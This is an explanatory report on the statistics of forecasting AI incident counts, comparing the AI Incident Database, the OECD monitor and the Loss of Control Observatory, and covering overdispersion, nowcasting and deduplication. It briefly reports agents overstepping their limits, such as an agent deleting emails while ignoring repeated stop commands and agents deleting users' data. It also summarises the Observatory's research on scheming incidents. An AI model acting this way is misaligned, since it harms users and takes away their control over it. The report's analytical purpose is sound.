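# Forecasting from short, noisy early time series of AI safety incidents

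## What an AI incident count measures

An AI incident is a distinct event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted against its user's intent. Several organisations collect such events from news stories, official documents and social media, and publish the counts. The series are young, and some cover only months. They are also hard to interpret, because a monthly total can rise when AI systems behave worse, more people use them, newspapers cover the subject more, or an editor clears a backlog. Anyone who wants to forecast next month's total, or judge such a forecast, needs to know what the total includes and how much it varies by chance.

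### Incidents, reports, near misses and hazards

The databases define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, uses a broad definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system is implicated. The archive's editors do not rule on whether the allegation is true.

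A report is one post, article or filing about an incident, and many reports can describe the same incident. In 2024 the archive held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). A forecaster who counts reports as incidents will measure press coverage, since a lawsuit or a regulator's letter adds a report about an old incident even when nothing new has gone wrong.

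The two databases classify near misses differently. AIID counts a near miss as an incident if something outside the system averted the harm. Its editors record an incident when a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "incident" for events that led to actual harm. It calls anything that could plausibly lead to harm a hazard, including near misses, such as the robot the worker stopped, and standing dangers, such as a flaw in a system's design.

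The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project, counts incidents whether or not they cause harm. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) counts unique events with clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and related behaviour includes openly acting against the user's intentions.

The same news can count as hundreds of incidents, one or none, depending on the counting rules. In August 2026, the press reported that the Observatory had logged more than 300 incidents in July. The OECD's automated monitor filed this coverage as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026). Under AIID's guide, an aggregate claim that nobody can resolve into identifiable events is not an incident by default.

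### Three kinds of source

AIID is a database whose editors read each source, check whether the event already has an entry, and write one if it does not. This makes individual entries fairly reliable, but the total depends on what the editors look for. Atherton's roundups listed 101 new incidents for August to October 2025, 108 for November 2025 to January 2026, and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The increase may not reflect a rise in harm. The 148 include a large group from Kosovo, added because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election and then worked backwards through the local press. Only 56 have an incident date between May and July 2026, and some of the others go back to 2020 and 2021. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred, and the warning also applies to charts that others build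 on the same data. MIT's incident tracker, which uses a language model to sort AIID's reports by type of risk, comes with advice to treat its trends as indicative only.

Automated news monitors use software in place of an editor. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor starts from a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event gets the majority label. Finally, the software compares each new event with similar ones already recorded and merges those that match.

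The procedure is fast and does not depend on one editor's curiosity, but it can count a long-running story more than once, because an article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to become a separate event. The OECD also replaced its older classifier in November 2024 and is relabelling the earlier entries, so a series crossing that date may mix labels from two classifiers. The normal volume of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is unclear too, since the methodology page gives both about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards a day. Some of the software's classifications are also questionable. In late October 2026, the monitor's incidents included an experiment in which an AI agent guided an injection into a mouse's brain, though nobody had reported any harm, and its hazards included Poland's purchase of military drones. Both are in the monitor's headline total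 of about 18,700.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Observatory with money from the UK government's AI Security Institute, as The News International reported in *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The Observatory's software searches X for users' posts that mention AI and scheming-like behaviour and include a screenshot or a link to the conversation. It scores each on a nine-point scale and counts each event that reaches five once. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose this method because news-based databases overrepresent deaths and human drama relative to technical mishaps, and can take weeks or months to add a case. Newspapers will rarely report that a coding agent deleted somebody's files, but the agent's owner may well complain online. But the count then depends on who uses X, what they find worth posting, and which words they choose.

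### From incidents to a count

All three sources fit one piece of bookkeeping, which the later sections use throughout:

**expected count = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability + false positives**

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, measured, for example, in users, sessions or agent-hours. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that an incident enters the count. False positives are entries that should not be in the count, such as a second entry for the same event. "Expected" means the average over many imagined repetitions of the month; the actual count will vary around it.

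Suppose people run 400,000 agent sessions in a month and one in a thousand ends in an incident, for a total of 400 incidents. Users notice 50% of them and describe 10% of those in posts, and the collector finds and accepts 40% of the posts. The reporting probability is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2%, so eight incidents enter the count. Two false positives bring the expected count to 10. The table compares this month with two versions of the next.

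| | First month | Next month: more use, better search | Next month: riskier systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (sessions) | 400,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 sessions | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Incidents that happened | 400 | 600 | 900 |
| Reporting probability | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Incidents recorded | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| False positives | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Expected count** | **10** | **20** | **20** |

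In the middle column, the count doubles while the incident rate stays flat, because use grew by half and the collector improved its search terms and now catches three fifths of the posts. In the last column, the only change is that the systems became more than twice as likely to misbehave. The count is 20 in both months, so no statistical analysis of the count alone can distinguish them.

Other industries account for this by measuring exposure. The AI Incident Database cites aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. There is no equivalent public measure of AI use. As a substitute, the OECD's monitor shows incidents as a share of all AI news. That share has fallen even as incidents seem to get more coverage, but its denominator is press coverage of AI, not use. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates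 without "a defensible exposure denominator".

Reporting probability is even harder to estimate, because nobody sees the incidents that went unrecorded. The available evidence suggests that it can be very low. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the newly disclosed incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later, so no outside database could have included them before then. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour in September 2026. Atherton's roundup for May to July lists 11 incidents under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The two figures are not directly comparable, since many of the companies' episodes would fail AIID's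 test of harm or near harm, but a great many would have to fail it to explain a gap of that size.

### How much a count moves by chance

Even if all four terms stay fixed, the count will not. The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which describes counts of independent events when there are very many opportunities for one and each has a tiny chance. If the expected count is λ, the probability of recording exactly k incidents is

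P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The Poisson model has a single parameter, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. With a mean of 10, the standard deviation is √10, about 3.2, and 96% of months fall between 4 and 16. On average, one month in twelve will have 15 or more incidents even if nothing has changed. A rise from 8 to 13 in consecutive months is ordinary noise, even though it is an increase of about 60%. A count of 20 or more should occur only about once in 290 months. A forecaster who sees one and believes the Poisson model can be fairly sure that the expected count has risen, but not whether use, reporting or the systems raised it.

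Incident counts are rarely that well behaved. Independence fails when one popular post prompts fifty other users to share their own stories, or when an editor spends a week on Kosovo. The counts then vary more than a Poisson model allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. The standard remedy is the negative binomial model. It treats each month as Poisson but lets the expected count itself wander from month to month, following a gamma distribution (a flexible curve over positive numbers) around a long-run mean μ. The variance becomes

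variance = μ + μ²/k

where k is now a dispersion parameter, and a smaller k means more clustering. As k grows very large the second term vanishes and the Poisson model returns.

With a mean of 10 again and k = 5, the variance rises from 10 to 30, and the range that holds about 95% of months widens to 2 to 22. A count of 20 or more now occurs about once in 17 months, so evidence that looked decisive under the Poisson model is weak once we assume this much clustering. Clustering still adds a lot of variation when counts are large. At a mean of 300, the Poisson standard deviation is 17, while the negative binomial one with k = 5 is 135. The value of k also has to be estimated from the data, and six or ten monthly counts give only a rough estimate.

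Splitting the same 50 incidents from five monthly counts into about 150 daily counts does not improve the estimate of the rate if incidents are independent and the rate is constant. The relative error is 1/√50, or 14%, either way. The error is larger if neighbouring days resemble each other, as they do when a new model or a viral story keeps people posting for a fortnight. If each day's deviation from the mean carries over to the next with correlation ρ, n days of data estimate the mean about as well as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent days would. With 150 days and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 17 independent days. Daily data do help to date a sudden jump, but they cannot show how counts usually respond to a major model release if the five months contain only two.

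### What a forecast can be about

People who say they are forecasting AI incidents may mean any of four things, and a count bears on them very unequally.

Past counts directly inform only a forecast of next month's recorded count. The forecaster doesn't need to know exposure or reporting probability, only that their product with the incident rate will keep changing roughly as it has. The forecasting question must specify the database, whether incidents are counted in the month they happened or the month they were entered, and the date on which the count will be read, because totals change afterwards. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which charts AIID's yearly figures, includes a note that figures for past years are still being updated.

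Subtracting the false positives from the recorded count and dividing by the reporting probability gives an estimate of the true number of incidents. A recorded count of 20 with two false positives implies 600 incidents if the reporting probability is 3% and 900 if it is 2%. No one knows that probability to within a percentage point, so uncertainty about it will usually add far more error to the estimate than chance variation in the count does.

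Calculating the rate of incidents per use also requires a measure of exposure, or how much AI systems are used. Most people mean this rate when they ask whether AI systems are becoming safer. If use grows fast enough, the rate can fall while both the recorded count and the true number of incidents rise.

Incident counts are least informative about the chance of a severe event. A few months of counts may include no severe incidents, and a forecaster who extrapolates from minor ones assumes that both kinds share the same causes and rise and fall together.

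## A ten-month example: the Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory has published enough about its method and counts to serve as a worked example. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs described the method in April 2026, with counts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience released further figures on 28 August, and several news outlets reported them. The two releases span about ten months, with a gap in the spring. A forecaster who read the paper in April and projected its growth rate forward would have overestimated June's count by a factor of eight.

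### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues built the Observatory's search of X from word lists, with over 1,000 keywords for scheming alone. Most of these were variants of 175 base terms such as "sandbag" and "without asking". They also added expressions of alarm such as "terrifying". The search returned 3,391,950 posts.

A cheap language model then removes posts that are plainly irrelevant. It is instructed to keep borderline posts, since a later stage can still reject them, and it kept 183,420, or 5.4%. The paper calls these posts "scheming-related incident reports", but that label is too strong, because fewer than one in 200 passed the next stage.

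At that stage a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads each post and its images and scores the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9. Under its instructions, by contrast, it should pick the lower score when unsure between two, and assume an ordinary error when unsure whether a behaviour is scheming. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that clearly shows misaligned or covert behaviour, and scheming must be more plausible than mundane explanations. The evidence may still be partial or the behaviour minor. After experiments were removed, 895 posts had scores of 5 or more.

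The last stage merges posts about the same event. The software first groups posts whose summaries use similar words, which gave 809 groups. It then joins groups that involve the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording overlaps a little, which left 690. A final review of every group with three or more posts brought the total to 698 incidents. The authors list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for this review.

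Merging makes the most difference for viral stories. An agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, deleted or archived hundreds of emails from a user's inbox while ignoring repeated commands to stop. That incident accounts for 112 of the 895 posts. Mistakes remain in both directions. The software had merged six separate cases of Claude deleting different users' data, and the review had to separate them. The review also split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, although by the paper's own descriptions one was a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another was a follow-up on an erased codebase, and a third was a round-up of several agents' misbehavior. The press had reported the database deletion in July 2025, so its October entry reflects when somebody posted about it. A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that the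 series follows the dates of posts, which can trail the events by months.

### How far to trust the scoring

To test the scoring, two expert reviewers scored 52 posts with the same rubric. The authors took the mean of the two scores as the human consensus, and had the reviewers talk it over where they differed by more than two points. Then they ran nine language models over the posts, three times each. Their measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which comes to

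κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

where disagreement is the average squared difference between two sets of scores, and the chance value is what that average would be after shuffling one of the sets. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two humans scored 0.70 against each other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the consensus, the best of the nine models, and it was also the most consistent from run to run, at 0.98.

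The authors conclude that the model agreed with the human consensus more than the two human raters agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favours the model. A consensus of two people averages out some of each person's error, so a competent third rater will usually agree better with the consensus than the two agree with each other. Picking the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also favours a model that scored well by chance.

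A bigger problem is that the 52 posts don't resemble the stream the model has to sort. They were chosen to include examples of every behaviour identified, alongside posts with no evidence of scheming. In the real stream, about 204 of every 205 posts fail. If the model wrongly passed one in 500 of the posts that ought to fail, it would produce about 365 false positives, or two fifths of the 895. A sample of 52 is too small to detect an error rate that low. Even if all 52 were posts that ought to fail and the model rejected every one, its true error rate could still be 5%.

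False positives do little harm to a forecast of the recorded count if they make up a steady share of it, because they inflate every month by the same proportion and leave the growth rate unchanged. A change in the scorer is the greater danger, since 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest passing score. A slightly stricter model or prompt could remove up to three quarters of the count without any change in how AI systems behave.

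### The counts as daily rates

The published windows differ in length, so the table converts their totals to incidents per day. The second row is the paper's total minus the first and last windows.

| Window | Days | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 32 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 | 88 | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 32 | 319 | 10.0 |
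| Peak in March 2026 | not given | not given | 10.5 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 31 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 9 July to 7 August 2026 | 30 | 338 | 11.3 |

The last four rows come from Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news item about the Centre's August release.

Press coverage concentrated on the near-doubling from June to July, and The News International ran the headline *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The increase looks less dramatic in daily rates. June's rate was about half that of late winter, so most of the doubling was a return to the level of February and March. July's rate, 9.9 incidents a day, was slightly below that of the last window in the paper and further below the March peak. July may still have been the highest calendar month, if the March peak came from a window that began in February.

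The 30 days ending on 7 August set the record, but only narrowly. If the March peak is also a 30-day average, it corresponds to about 315 incidents, against 338 in the later window. Under a Poisson model, the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of √(315 + 338), or about 26, so a gap of 23 could easily arise by chance. Clustering would increase the standard deviation and make the gap even less notable. A moving window also has many more chances to produce a high than a calendar month does, because it can end on any day.

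The windows for July's count of 306 and the later count of 338 share 23 days, so neither count independently confirms the other. Subtracting one from the other shows that the first seven days of August had 32 more incidents than the first eight days of July. The rate was therefore higher in early August than in early July.

Few later figures are available. On 8 September, InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) relayed the Centre's assessment that the last two months had the highest figures since monitoring began. June, at 5.3 a day, cannot be one of those months. The assessment makes sense if it refers to July and August, but InternetUA gave no total for August.

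### What the August figures leave open

By 9 August the Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents. News outlets disagree about when that total begins. The News International and Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) both assigned more than 1,600 incidents to 2026. Sina's headline did too, but its article gives only the number identified by 9 August, with no starting date. The headline also misprints the rise from June to July, which the article correctly gives as 93.67%. The paper's data start in October, but Eastern Eye reported that monitoring began in November 2025, and Sina reported that the Observatory was founded in February 2026.

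If the total runs from October, subtracting the paper's 698 incidents, the 464 from June and July, and about 100 for the first nine days of August leaves roughly 400 for the 80 days from 13 March to 31 May, or 5 a day. The daily count would then have dropped soon after its March peak and stayed near June's level.

If the total starts in January, and January and early February had the average rate in the table's second row, the total includes about 460 incidents up to 12 March instead of 698. That leaves about 640 for the same 80 days, or 8 a day, which would fit a gradual decline from 10.5 a day in March to 5.3 in June.

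Both histories are believable, so the arithmetic can't show which is right. October is the more natural reading of a running total, and a misprinted headline is weak evidence against it. But a forecaster should leave the spring blank rather than fill it in from either reading.

It is also unclear whether the Centre changed its collection or scoring after March. Claude Opus 4.6 scored all the posts from the paper's five months, which makes those counts more consistent. It came out only in February 2026, so it must have scored the autumn posts retrospectively. The August coverage gives no information on whether the Centre used the same model, prompt and passing mark for the summer counts. If it did not, the change in scoring could explain some of the fall from 10 a day to 5.3, or some of the rise back to 11.3.

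The search terms include product names, such as OpenClaw, which according to the paper dates from November 2025, after the first window had closed. The Centre will miss some posts about newer products if it leaves the list alone, but updating the list changes the reporting probability. General terms such as "ai" and "llm" reduce both problems, since many posts about a new product will contain one of them.

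### Projecting the winter's growth

The paper's headline result is a 4.9-fold rise from the first window to the last. The simplest way to turn it into a forecast is to assume steady exponential growth. The midpoints of the two windows lie 120 days apart, so the daily growth rate is

g = ln(319 / 65) / 120 = 0.0133

and the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 52 days. This amounts to 49% growth per 30 days, close to the 47% a month that Shaffer Shane and colleagues estimated from the daily counts. They offered their figure as a description of the five months and made no forecast from it.

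The middle of June comes 111 days after the midpoint of the last window, enough time for 2.1 doublings. The rate would have grown from 10 incidents a day to about 43, or roughly 1,300 in June. The Observatory recorded 158. The next table adds the later windows and two alternative forecasts, one that draws a straight line through the same two points and one that holds the last observed rate constant.

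| Window | Steady doubling | Straight line | No change | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 1,300 | 520 | 300 | 158 |
| July 2026 | 2,020 | 600 | 310 | 306 |
| 9 July to 8 August, less one day | 2,160 | 590 | 300 | 338 |

The last row covers the 30 days to 7 August. Steady doubling is by far the worst of the three, and small numbers explain little of its error. The growth rate is uncertain because the first window had only 65 incidents, and the daily counts varied 1.8 times as much around their trend as they would under a Poisson model. Including both sources of error gives a 95% range of about 860 to 1,970 for June's expected count, but the recorded count was 158. The forecast failed because the growth rate changed, and the range doesn't account for that risk because it was calculated assuming a constant rate.

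A careful reader could have seen in April that growth from October to March had not been steady. Steady growth would have produced about 415 incidents in the 88 days between the two windows, but there were only 314, a quarter fewer. The rise was therefore concentrated towards the end. It could have been the start of faster growth, a lasting step up or a temporary burst, and two endpoints were not enough to tell which. After rising almost fivefold in four months, the daily rate dipped deeply during the next five months and ended them only 13% higher.

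The no-change forecast did much better, although its near-perfect result for July was partly luck, since its June forecast was almost double the actual figure. Any more elaborate model for this series should at least beat the no-change forecast.

### What could explain the rise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the count may have risen because of more capable models, wider adoption of agentic models, changes in how people report incidents, or changes in the models' propensity to misbehave, but they do not claim to know the cause. They note that the rise coincided with a run of new releases. They also note that incidents rose faster than posts about scheming in general, which grew 1.7-fold, but concede that people may have become better at posting good evidence.

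In the terms introduced earlier, adoption raises exposure, propensity raises the incident rate, and reporting habits change the reporting probability. Capability can affect all three. A more capable coding agent attracts more users and gets longer tasks and wider permissions, so it has more opportunities to do something its user will want to complain about.

The authors acknowledge that they have no measure of use. Estimating a model's propensity to scheme would take "denominator data", the number of interactions in which it could have schemed but did not. They therefore say that their method cannot rank models by propensity or reliably track changes in it. They suggest that the counts can still indicate whether prevalence, meaning how common such incidents are overall, is rising or falling. That holds only while the probability that an incident is reported stays roughly constant, and their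 list of explanations includes a change in reporting.

The probability that an incident is reported also varies widely by type of use. X has many technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, and Eastern Eye reported that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. A developer whose agent deletes a directory will probably notice, understand what happened and have followers interested in a screenshot. An employee bound by confidentiality may see the same thing and post nothing, and a patient using a health chatbot may never realise that anything went wrong. If agents spread from programming into offices and hospitals, incidents could multiply where the Observatory would detect few of them. The authors think their data almost certainly understate the true rate, but they cannot estimate by how much.

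Some entries may not be scheming at all. Screenshots can be fake, and users can leave out the prompt that provoked the behaviour. Even if the transcript is authentic, an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions or lost track of them. The authors acknowledge that the more severe harms in their data, including deleted databases and an outage of Amazon's cloud infrastructure, could have such explanations. The distinction matters for forecasting because better models might misunderstand instructions less often while becoming more inclined to work around restrictions, and the count includes both kinds of incident.

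## Correcting the latest months for late and duplicate reports

The last few months of an incident series matter most to a forecast but are usually the least reliable, because some of their incidents have not reached the database yet. On a chart, the missing entries look like a fall in incidents. When they arrive, that fall disappears and a new one appears in the most recent months. *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay* (2020), which used Swedish data, warns of "dangerous illusory downward trends". Statisticians correct for this with a nowcast, an estimate of what the latest period's count will be once late reports have arrived.

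Duplicate reports can inflate the counts for the latest months, because a story that people are still retelling may be counted several times before anyone merges the copies. A new classifier can raise or lower the count.

### Three dates for one incident

Each incident has an occurrence date, a report date and a database entry date. The viral OpenClaw email deletion happened on 23 February 2026, and posts about it appeared on X over 17 days. According to Atherton's roundup, AIID created its entry between May and July, at least two months after the deletion.

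A monthly series by date of entry is complete as soon as the month ends, but it rises and falls with the editors' workload. Forecasters studying AI systems will usually want the series by date of event, but its latest months are incomplete.

Even the date of the event can be a guess. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the day of the harmful event or the first known harm. If editors can't establish either, they may use the date of a lawsuit, then the first public report, and finally the publication date of their main source. These fallback dates make the reporting delay look shorter than it was. Some incidents have no single date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm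 came into use, or when the harm to the families ended.

Counts from news monitors can also place incidents in the wrong month. The OECD entry about the Observatory's July total is dated 29 August, so counting by that date would put July's surge in August.

### The reporting triangle

The standard correction starts with a table of when incidents happened and how long they took to enter the database. The invented example below shows six months of incidents as recorded by 30 June.

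| Month of event | Entered same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Known by 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| February | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| March | 13 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 26 |
| April | 12 | 8 | 4 | | 24 |
| May | 16 | 4 | | | 20 |
| June | 14 | | | | 14 |

The empty cells are for dates that haven't happened yet. The filled cells form a triangle, which is why the table is called a reporting triangle. In the last column alone, incidents appear to fall by almost half between March and June.

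The first step in filling the gap is to work out how much a month's count grows with each extra month of waiting, using only months with counts from both before and after that wait. January to May had a combined 60 incidents when each month ended and 90 a month later, a growth factor of 1.5. The total for January to April grew from 70 after one month to 84 after two, a factor of 1.2. The total for January to March grew from 60 after two months to 66 after three, a factor of 1.1.

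June has all three steps left, so its count should grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.98. The known share of June's incidents is therefore 1/1.98, or 51%. May has two steps left and a known share of 1/1.32, or 76%, and April has one step left and a known share of 1/1.1, or 91%. Dividing each month's count by its known share gives the nowcast.

| Month | Known by 30 June | Share known | Estimated total | 95% range |
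|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 24 | 91% | 26 | 24 to 31 |
| May | 20 | 76% | 26 | 21 to 34 |
| June | 14 | 51% | 28 | 18 to 41 |

The corrected series is 20, 20, 26, 26, 26, 28, which no longer shows a fall. But June's range is wide enough to include both a sharp drop and an increase of more than half. The range accounts for random variation in the late reports and error in the growth factors, but it assumes that incidents are independent. Clustering would make it wider.

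The range widens because a smaller sample now has to stand in for a larger missing part. If p is the share known and N the estimated total, and p is exactly right, the standard deviation of the error is

√(N(1 − p)/p)

For a month that will end with about 30 incidents, the standard error of the estimated total is 1.8 incidents when 90% are known, 3.2 at 75%, 5.5 at 50%, 9.5 at 25% and 16 at 10%. An error in the assumed share also changes the estimate more when the share is small. Using 85% instead of 90% raises the estimate from 30 to 32 when 27 incidents are known, while using 5% instead of 10% raises it from 30 to 60 when three are known.

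The calculation also assumes that no reports arrive after three months. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) recommends setting a maximum delay long enough to cover nearly all cases and dropping the cases that exceed it, because recording them at the maximum would bias the estimates. AIID adds some incidents years late, so no practical maximum would cover them all. A forecaster can still predict how many of June's incidents will be in the database by the end of September, and should word the forecasting question that way.

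### From insurance and AIDS to Bayesian models

Actuaries call this calculation the chain ladder and use it to estimate what an insurer will owe for accidents that have happened but have not yet led to a claim. Statisticians tracking AIDS in the 1980s had a similar problem, because case reports could reach the health authorities months after diagnosis. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) cites a 1994 paper by the statistician Jerald Lawless for the general problem of events that have occurred but have not yet been reported.

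Bayesian versions treat the empty cells as unknown quantities with probability distributions. In the usual set-up, as *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021) describes it, the expected count in each cell is

expected count = α(t) × β(d)

where α(t) is the underlying number of events in period t and β(d) is the probability of a delay of d periods. The model in *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) draws many plausible sets of parameters, simulates the missing cells from a negative binomial distribution for each set, and adds them to the known counts. The spread of the resulting totals gives the range directly, with clustering included.

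*Generative Bayesian modeling* also smooths the epidemic curve over time, lets the delays change from week to week, and allows for weekdays on which fewer reports come in. Few incident series have enough data to support all of this. With 14 incidents in the latest month, a Bayesian model is mainly useful for giving a range that reflects the uncertainty and for including outside knowledge about delays.

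Epidemiologists now make predictions about the recent past. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a project in which modelling teams submit weekly predictions covering 42 days, 31 of which have already passed.

### When editors search backwards

The chain ladder works if late reports keep arriving as they did before, but at AIID they often arrive in batches. The next table sorts the 148 entries from Atherton's May to July roundup by incident date and separates the entries about Kosovo, most of which came from one editor's search of the local press.

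| Incident date | New entries | About Kosovo |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2024 | 12 | 0 |
| 2025 | 41 | 6 |
| January to April 2026 | 35 | 1 |
| May 2026 | 28 | 8 |
| June 2026 | 13 | 0 |
| July 2026 | 15 | 0 |
| No date | 4 | 0 |

May has almost twice as many entries as July, but Kosovo accounts for eight of the extra 13. Without Kosovo, May, June and July have 20, 13 and 15 entries. Late reporting therefore seems to explain less of the difference than one might expect, given that editors had three months to find May's incidents.

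The July data are still incomplete. Atherton notes that several agentic incidents from the end of the month missed the cut-off and will appear in the next roundup. These are the most relevant cases for anyone forecasting loss-of-control incidents.

A batch of late reports can distort a nowcast. Suppose an editor of the invented database searches old newspapers in June and adds six more incidents from March. The last growth factor rises from 1.1 to 1.2, which raises the estimates for April, May and June by 9%, or about seven incidents in all. Those seven will be added only if somebody searches for incidents from the later months in a similar way.

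A search of recent news causes a different error. If six of June's 14 incidents came from a search that left nothing more to find, the correction should scale up only the other eight. The estimate is then 8 × 1.98 + 6, or about 22, instead of 28.

A batch makes the total of one diagonal in the triangle unusually large, because cells filled in the same calendar month lie on the same diagonal. In the original table, the diagonals for April, May and June total 23, 29 and 25, so none stands out. Six extra March incidents added in June would raise that month's total to 31. The best remedy is to mark batch entries, leave them out when estimating delays and scaling up the counts, and then add them back unscaled.

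Using only recent delays is a weaker remedy. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) fits its model to a recent window so that the model reflects current reporting rather than the whole outbreak. This helps when editors gradually become faster or slower. But a batch in the window distorts the estimated delays more, because there are fewer ordinary reports to dilute it.

Delay corrections cannot recover incidents that nobody collects. AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to limited data collection rather than a true decline in incidents. The paper does not estimate how many incidents are missing. Only one of the 148 entries in the 2026 roundup is dated 2022, so backfilling is adding few of them. A trend line that starts in 2022 will therefore exaggerate later growth.

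Comparisons between years need counts taken about equally long after each year ended. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The security consultancy RockCyber quotes the same 233 from the 2025 edition, so the 2024 figure probably dates from early 2025 and hasn't been updated. The two figures are still roughly comparable, because both counts were probably taken soon after the year ended, when they were similarly incomplete. Updating only the 2025 count would exaggerate the growth. If Stanford took its count before May, the 41 incidents from 2025 in Atherton's roundup would raise 362 to 403, and growth over the old 233 would rise from 55% to 73%.

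### Duplicates

Merging duplicates has to come before any correction for delay. If a database adds four late incidents and merges two old ones into one, its count rises by three, and a growth factor based on that net change measures neither late reporting nor merging. The same merging rule should also apply to every month.

The viral email deletion drew 112 posts, all in the last window that Shaffer Shane and colleagues analysed. That window has 319 incidents after duplicates are merged. If each of the 112 posts had counted separately, it would have had 430 incidents, and the reported 4.9-fold rise would have been 6.6-fold.

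Merged incidents also need a consistent date. The Observatory represents each group by its highest-scoring post, or by the original first-person account where it can identify one. Eleven posts about Claude deleting a user's home directory span 90 days, so the date of the highest-scoring post could put the incident in the wrong month, and the date of the earliest post is a safer choice.

New posts can change old counts. If a March post resembles two separate groups from January, the Observatory's software can merge all three into one incident. A differently worded post about the same event may count as a new incident if it appears more than 60 days after the others. The whole archive therefore needs merging again whenever new data arrive.

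Some of the overlap in an edited database may be deliberate. Atherton and McGregor let editors record a campaign and an event within it as separate incidents if both entries are useful. In an example from Atherton, an investment fraud called Quantum AI, active since around 2020, has one entry, and a deepfake of the Irish politician Heather Humphreys used in that fraud has another. Separate entries make the archive easier to search, but a forecaster has to decide whether to count campaigns, events or both, and apply that choice to the entire series.

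### When the classifier changes

Changing the classifier can cause an abrupt shift in the series even when the pattern of incidents hasn't changed. In preparation for such a change, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two expert reviewers. The eight included Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker had been using to classify AIID's incidents. The reviewers independently classified ten incidents in five ways, including severity of harm and risk level under the EU's AI Act, and then reached a consensus.

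The experts often disagreed. Their weighted kappa, the measure of agreement used to test the Observatory's scoring, was only 0.31 on severity. Several models agreed with the consensus at least that well, but that is a low standard. On EU risk level, the experts reached 0.56, while four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance.

The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the prompt. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the agreement between the experts on every classification. This result is encouraging but probably too favourable, because the team tuned and tested the prompt on the same ten incidents. The sample is also small, so eight correct answers out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%. MIT plans a larger study and will hold back some human-reviewed incidents to check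 the new system.

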